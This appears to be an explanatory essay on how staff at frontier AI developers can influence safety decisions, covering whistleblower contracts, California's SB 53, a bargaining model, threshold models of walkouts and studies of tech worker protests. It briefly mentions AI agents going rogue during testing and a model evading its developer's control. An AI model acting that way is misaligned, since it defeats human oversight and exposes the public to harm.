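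OpenAI said it "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations to keep its models easy to monitor, keep its promise to outside evaluators and support open discussion. The researchers were more worried about their former colleagues, who they said were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the episode could deter employees from speaking, because those who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they won't break it too.

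### Contracts, equity and silence

People who resign no longer fear dismissal, but their contracts may still restrict what they say. A confidentiality agreement bars them from revealing the company's secrets, and a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticizing it, even if they reveal nothing secret.

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who left in April 2024, refused. He said this meant giving up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity, and it released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. Kokotajlo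 was still bound by the confidentiality agreements he had signed when he joined. At Google DeepMind, some British staff still had contracts in 2026 that banned them from criticizing the company for life.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risk and to let staff raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which mostly cover illegal conduct, offer little help when the risks are not yet illegal. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted the letter in full.

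Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the group accused the company of recklessness but offered few details. Confidentiality makes this hard to avoid, because a researcher who describes a failed safety test may break a contract. Speaking only in general terms, however, makes the researcher easier to ignore. Robinson's best-known example, the failure to stop AI agents going rogue during testing, was already public.

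Employees who own shares may keep quiet even without an agreement requiring it, because they could lose money if their warnings frighten investors. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a reported valuation of up to $2 trillion and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up the equity made him more credible, but few people could easily accept that financial loss.

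### What California's SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It protects some people who report dangers that involve no lawbreaking. The 2024 letter had described the lack of such protection.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee of a covered developer may report a violation of the Act. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. It is unclear how far that definition reaches. An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities presumably qualifies, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not, even though he would know a lot about how capable the next model was becoming.

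The danger must also be severe. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.

To be protected, the employee must also report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The Act does not list journalists, social media or outside safety organisations. Hubinger and Marks therefore probably had no protection under SB 53 for their public posts, and relied on Anthropic's tolerance.

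Messages to METR or Redwood Research would not count for the three people OpenAI fired either. They would have a better case if they had also reported a catastrophic risk to a manager. If they could show that the report contributed to their firing, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway, and could no longer rely on a general statement about sensitive information.

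Developers may not use contracts or internal policies to stop covered employees from making protected reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give a quarterly summary of the reports to all directors except any whom a report implicates (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). This could make directors less dependent on the chief executive for information than OpenAI's old board was.

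Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that reduced the $10 million maximum penalty and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. One critic told San Francisco Public Press that lawmakers had narrowed the protections to certain people in certain parts of a company. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still describes the law as a step forward, partly because employers must tell staff about their rights.

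SB 53 protects people who pass on information but gives them no right to stop work. Employees who walked out over a dangerous release would therefore have to rely on federal labour law, which offers little protection unless the dispute concerns their own working conditions.

### Has anyone stopped work together over safety?

As of the start of December 2026, no group of employees at a frontier AI developer is known to have stopped work together over a safety decision. Curi called that autumn's unrest a grassroots rebellion, but the actions she described were letters, public posts and a resignation. Some DeepMind staff had discussed research strikes in May, mainly over military customers, but none had taken place by December.

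OpenAI's safety researchers came closest to a mass resignation in 2024, when at least seven of them left within a few months. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for all of them, but suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready to handle it. They left one at a time, with no joint demand and no offer to stay if the company changed course. OpenAI could replace them or reorganise their work, and it did some of both. It put Schulman in charge of the Superalignment team's work after the team's leaders left, and created a mission alignment team that year, which it dissolved in February 2026, according to Tech Brew (2026).

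Smaller refusals may have gone unreported. The nine Google engineers who declined to build the air gap in early 2018 kept their action out of the news for months, and a team that delayed a risky test would have even less reason to publicise it. A stoppage large enough to hold up a major release would be much harder to hide.

Marks's explanation of why companies keep building probably also applies to many of their employees. If they expect a less responsible competitor to take the lead, they may think that stopping work would increase the danger. Google's staff could protest against Maven without believing that the Pentagon would give up on AI, because many of them wanted no part in the work. But refusing to take part doesn't help someone who fears human extinction if another company builds the same system a few months later.

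## When a threat to stop work or quit is strong enough

OpenAI's board gave way within two days when nearly all its staff threatened to leave, but Google signed its 2026 Pentagon contract despite letters with a thousand names on them. A simple bargaining model accounts for much of the difference. Management yields when

*p* × *L* > *V*

where *p* is the chance, as management sees it, that staff will carry out their threat if it refuses, *L* is what the company would lose if they did, and *V* is what the disputed decision is worth to the company.

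The chance *p* depends on how many people make the threat and how much they would lose by carrying it out. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) borrows a definition of bargaining power under which workers are strong if they can impose losses on an employer who refuses to agree, and can avoid or absorb their own. People with another job offer lose little by leaving, so managers have more reason to believe their threats. Discontent alone doesn't raise *p* much. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) reports that in staff surveys at Facebook in 2020, confidence in the company's leaders fell from 75 to 47 percent within weeks after it left up President Trump's post about looting. Nearly all of the unhappy staff kept working, and the post stayed up.

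The loss *L* is the damage that remains after the company has hired replacements, reassigned people and taken any other steps it can to limit the harm. Researchers disagree about its size. Belfield thought technology companies were vulnerable because their products need constant maintenance and consumers can turn against them. Boag and colleagues thought a company would suffer no immediate harm if its software engineers stopped fixing bugs and building features, and that the long-term harm would be hard to measure. Both may be right about different jobs. A chatbot could fail within days if nobody maintained the machines it runs on, but its users would notice nothing for months if the people designing its successor stopped work.

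A few people in the right place can therefore cause a larger loss than many people elsewhere. Boag and colleagues take an example from the union organiser and scholar Jane McAlevey, who studied a union drive at a Smithfield pork factory. On their own, workers in the livestock department could refuse to let the hogs off the trucks, which stopped the production line and backed up traffic on a major highway.

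The value *V* includes the revenue from the decision and anything else the company would lose by giving in, such as its freedom to refuse the next demand. For Google in 2026, the contract's price was probably a small part of *V*, because the government had just shown what it might do to a supplier that refused. McAlevey's rule is that "High concession costs require high power". Staff can also lower *V* by asking for less. OpenAI would lose far less by narrowing a gap in its contract's surveillance clause than by giving up the contract.

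### Two invented companies

All figures in this table are invented. The small developer's staff want it to reverse a board decision, and the large company's staff want it to drop a customer.

| | Small developer | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 400 | 100,000 |
| Staff threatening to quit | 380 | 1,000 |
| Chance that they would do it (*p*) | 30% | 10% |
| Loss if they did (*L*) | $20 billion | $1.5 billion |
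| Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | $6 billion | $150 million |
| Value of the decision (*V*) | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Does management yield? | Yes | No |
| Chance above which it would yield | 7.5% | 67% |

The small developer would lose most of its value, so its managers should yield even if they think the threat is probably a bluff. The large company would spend an average of $1.5 million replacing each person who left, and its managers should yield only if they are at least two-thirds sure of a mass departure.

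Now suppose the 1,000 people at the large company include twenty engineers it needs to finish its main product, and that this raises the loss to $15 billion. The chance is still 10 percent, but the expected loss is now $1.5 billion, so management yields. The other 980 people contribute very little to that result.

The model leaves out three things that mattered in the real cases. Managers have to estimate *p* and *L* and can get them badly wrong, as OpenAI's directors did when they expected staff not to feel strongly about Sam Altman's dismissal. Bad publicity can cost a company money before anyone leaves, so a petition without a threat can still succeed when *V* is as small as it was for Project Maven. The people who decide may also not be the ones who would bear the loss. OpenAI's independent directors owned no shares, so a fall in the company's value would not have cost them anything,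 but they did have to worry about whether there would be an organisation left to govern.

### How a walkout spreads

Staff who want to make a credible threat first have to find out whether their colleagues will join them. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, which is the number or proportion of other people who must act before that person does. At that point, joining in starts to do the person more good than harm. Someone with a threshold of zero will act alone, while someone with a threshold of fifty waits for fifty others.

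A hundred employees might have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The employee with a threshold of 0 walks out, and that one departure is enough for the employee with a threshold of 1 to follow. Two departures are enough for the employee with a threshold of 2, and so on until all hundred have left.

If the employee whose threshold was 1 has a new mortgage, say, and now needs to see two colleagues leave first, the instigator still walks out, but nobody follows because nobody has a threshold of 1 any more. A manager comparing the two offices would probably think that the staff in one were furious and the staff in the other were content, although 99 of the hundred people feel exactly the same in both.

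How staff feel on average is therefore a poor guide to how many will join. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* calculates turnout from the distribution of thresholds across the group, because a gap in that distribution can stop an action early. If everyone would join once one colleague did, but nobody is prepared to go first, the whole group will stay at work.

In real offices, people watch their own team more closely than a company-wide total, and a news story can change many thresholds in an afternoon. People also need to see who has already acted, so it mattered that Google closed mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. Organisers can look for gaps in support beforehand with what McAlevey calls structure tests. They ask colleagues to do something small, such as signing a petition or wearing a particular shirt, and note which floors or departments hardly respond.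 Members of the Alphabet Workers Union have a background they can use on video calls.

### What a secret ballot changes

In a secret ballot, everyone answers at once instead of reacting to the people who have already left, as they do in a walkout. Suppose the hundred employees in the office where only one person walked out have the same thresholds as before, but now vote on a strike that will go ahead only if a majority supports it. Anyone with a threshold of 50 or less can safely vote yes, because the strike will not happen unless at least fifty colleagues vote for it too. That makes 51 people, a bare majority. If they keep their word and stop work, the employee with a threshold of 51 joins them, then the employee with a threshold of 52, and so on until all hundred are on strike.

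One person can also change the result of a ballot. If one of those 51 people had been willing to strike only when 60 colleagues did, the vote would have tied and the strike would have failed. But the organisers would have learned that 50 people were ready to strike, whereas they learned of only one from the failed walkout. Management would have learned this too, which could help the staff if managers had expected 5% support or hurt them if managers had expected 90%.

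Managers also have less reason to discount a secret ballot than a petition with visible signatures, because nobody votes yes in secret just to avoid standing out. They may therefore set *p* higher after a ballot than after a petition with the same support.

### What studies of technology workers have found

Technology workers' protests have mostly shown employers how many people object, and rarely how many would stop work. Boag and colleagues classified 150 actions, up to the end of 2021, from the ethics entries in the Collective Action in Tech archive, which draws mainly on news reports. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions, 13 were assemblies and 11 were protest strikes. In nine cases, workers set up an institution of their own, such as a union. Boag and colleagues found no strike by a majority of a company's workers.

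Engineers seem to protest mostly by letter. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021) identified 25 actions involving AI between 2010 and 2020 from the same archive, ten of them against particular corporate contracts. They counted as AI workers both the people who design the systems and the people whom algorithms manage, such as delivery drivers. Food delivery drivers in China went on strike at least 45 times in 2019, and shoppers for the American delivery company Instacart walked out that November. The designers nearly always wrote to their employers, apart from the nine Google engineers who refused to build the air gap. The difference may be because the drivers were protesting about their own pay and safety, while most of the designers objected to how other people would use their work.

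Employee letters used to work better. Boag and colleagues noticed that in 2017 and 2018 a vocal 1 to 3 percent of a workforce sometimes won, partly because companies feared for their ability to recruit. Companies then learned that if they faced only a letter, they could put up with a few weeks of bad press. The difference between Google's responses in 2018 and 2026 fits this pattern well, although the government's threats in 2026 would also explain much of it.

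Having scarce skills appears to strengthen workers' threats to stop work or quit. Belfield judged that four of five economic conditions affecting workers' bargaining power favoured AI researchers: the nature of the products, the need for highly skilled people, the shortage of such people, and the researchers' commitment to acting together. The fifth, the structure of bargaining, did not, because few researchers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Belfield illustrated this with a handful of well-known cases from 2013 to 2019. Boag and colleagues point out that these are too few to explain why some campaigns succeed and others fail.

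*No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024), a later study with a larger sample, examined 71 incidents between 2008 and 2023 in which an employer's or platform's AI harmed the people working for it. Workers with recognised expertise or a strong position in the labour market were more likely to get the problem fixed, and those without either had to rely more on courts and regulators. The study did not cover attempts to stop a release or drop a customer, where an employer usually has more to lose.

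*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes over AI involving students, campaigners and regulators as well as employees. The outcomes depended partly on how much the institution would lose by conceding and whether it had a workable alternative to the disputed system. Victories were often partial, and institutions sometimes reversed them, as Google did with its weapons pledge.

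A failed protest may still make the next one stronger. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that when technology workers protest about social issues, labour activism at the same company becomes more likely six months to a year later. They argue that protesting together builds solidarity and brings workers into conflict with management, which pushes them to organise over their own jobs. Google DeepMind's London staff went from a letter about military contracts in 2024 to a union campaign in February 2025, which is roughly the same interval.

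None of these studies can show how often staff protests succeed. The archive records individual actions rather than whole campaigns, and its entries often omit how many people took part. It also depends on English-language news. According to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 58 percent of the actions it listed up to 2020 took place at seven American companies. A team that quietly refused a task and succeeded would probably not appear, so the archive could make small refusals look rarer and less effective than they are.

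### What stoppages have done to safety

A stoppage that puts pressure on an employer can also harm the public. Economists have measured this harm in hospitals and a tyre factory, but nobody has done so at an AI developer. Google's 2018 walkout was large but lasted a day at most.

Gruber and Kleiner's *Do Strikes Kill?* (2012) compared patients admitted during nurses' strikes in New York State between 1984 and 2004 with patients at the same hospitals at other times and at hospitals without strikes. Patients admitted during a strike were 18.3 percent more likely to die in hospital and 5.7 percent more likely to be readmitted within thirty days. They were about as ill as usual, so the most likely explanation is worse care. Hospitals that hired replacement nurses did no better than those that didn't.

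These strikes happened after Congress began requiring unions to give hospitals ten days' notice. The notice may have prevented some deaths, but evidently it did not make the strikes safe.

Krueger and Mas (2004), in *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations*, studied a Bridgestone/Firestone plant in Decatur, Illinois, whose tyres were prone to losing their treads. During a long and bitter strike there in the mid-1990s, the company brought in replacement workers. Several independent data sets showed that the plant made more defective tyres during the dispute. The replacements' inexperience can't fully explain this, because defects were especially common around the time the company demanded concessions before the strike, and again when many replacements and returning strikers were working side by side. Resentment, or poor cooperation between people who disliked each other, probably caused some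 of the defects.

The hospital findings apply best to staff who run AI systems that customers already use. These staff watch for attacks, deal with failures and block dangerous uses, and the system, like a hospital, stays open to the public while they are away. Substitutes who don't know the system may not help much. But unlike a hospital, a developer can restrict or switch off its service without leaving patients untreated, though some customers may depend on it for urgent work.

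If researchers building the next model stop work, nobody immediately receives worse care, and the delay could leave more time for testing. The danger looks more like Decatur's. A company that went ahead with a release using a depleted and angry team, or replacements who had never tested that kind of model, could miss a fault that its usual staff would have caught. The Decatur study also suggests that the problems may start before anyone walks out and continue after everyone returns.

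Both comparisons have limits. Hospital deaths and failed tyres are easy to count, and each harms a few people. A missed fault in a widely used model could affect millions of people at once or nobody, so hospital averages are a poor guide to the worst case.

### Who is left after the resignations

When people resign over a company's conduct, the most worried usually go first. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company because they thought its products might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. If their replacements care less about the issue, the company ends up with a more compliant workforce.

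Resignations can weaken later protests more than their number suggests, because the people who resign on principle are often the ones who would have started a walkout. In Granovetter's office of a hundred, suppose the employee with a threshold of zero, who would walk out even if nobody else had, resigns. The other 99 are as willing as before, but none of them will go first, so a walkout that everyone would have joined no longer happens. Dismissing that employee would have the same effect, at least if it did not anger the others.

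Sofia Liguori's resignation from Google DeepMind shows how quitting can weaken a union campaign and may also help it. She had worked on the campaign, which lost a committed supporter shortly before a ballot. But she publicised the lifelong ban on criticism in her employment contract, and employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may have made the company more cautious in dealing with the organisers. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic prompted two senior colleagues to say publicly that they shared many of his fears. A resignation can lower other people's thresholds if they hear about it and think the person was right.

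Whether the loss outweighs the gain probably depends on how many people leave and how publicly. One well-explained resignation may encourage colleagues, while twenty quiet departures over time mostly leave them with fewer allies. New recruits could make up for the loss if they care as much as the people they replace, and Belfield thought university courses in AI ethics might produce such recruits. No published study has surveyed a developer's staff before and after a wave of resignations, so any estimate of the effect's size is a guess.

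### If AI does more of the research

Staff at AI developers are building systems that could do their own jobs. Automation would reduce *L*, because a company could carry on with fewer people. Suppose the small developer in the table automates enough of its research that losing 380 employees would cost it $4 billion instead of $20 billion. At the same 30 percent chance, the expected loss falls to $1.2 billion. That is less than the $1.5 billion the decision is worth, so management now refuses. The chance *p* might also fall, since people with fewer job offers are less willing to quit.

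For now, the most sought-after researchers are still very hard to replace. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, who runs what is now Google DeepMind, advised researchers to "vote with their feet", because there were too few of them to meet demand. Belfield thought that new graduates might gradually end this shortage. At the time, specialists with little or no experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Companies have since offered far larger packages, which suggests that demand for top researchers has grown faster than supply. Curi adds that these researchers' shares often vest on favourable terms, which should make leaving cheaper for them and their threats easier to believe.

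DeepMind's London office also acts as if it needs its staff. Steinhorn reports that it has not laid anyone off in years and that its human resources staff worry about losing researchers. The technology changes so fast that a model may be out of date before a new hire has learned to work on it. Most of this evidence comes from people who want the union to win, but the absence of layoffs would be hard to explain if the company thought researchers were easy to replace.

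Staff at AI developers could lose their bargaining power. The employees who signed July's statement on pacing AI wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Layoffs at other technology companies have already weakened ordinary engineers' position, however many of those layoffs AI caused. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before managers can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. *No Simple Fix* concludes that workers are more likely to succeed if they act while they still have expertise and market power, which supports the organisers' timing. But only 3.7 percent of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union.

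In other industries, employers have also begun to use technology against strikes. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, examined 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, and found 19 instances of digital technology assisting scabbing, or doing strikers' work. They did not seek the employers' side, and one of them had helped to organise the Boston campaign. The jobs were very different from AI research, but an AI developer would be better placed than a coffee chain to cover strikers' work with software.

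Automation could strengthen the bargaining position of the few people it does not replace. If AI did most of the work at a developer with 400 staff, and fifty people remained to choose the AI's goals and check its results, losing ten of those fifty might do more damage than losing a hundred people does today. Fifty people can also coordinate much more easily, because they can find out over lunch what their colleagues think. Their position would be something like that of the livestock workers at the pork factory. But a company can afford to pay fifty people extremely well, and can choose them partly for their loyalty.

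The last fifty employees would have leverage only as long as the company needed people to check the research. If managers came to trust AI systems to supervise other AI systems, a strike by those employees would remove the human check on the research without necessarily stopping it.
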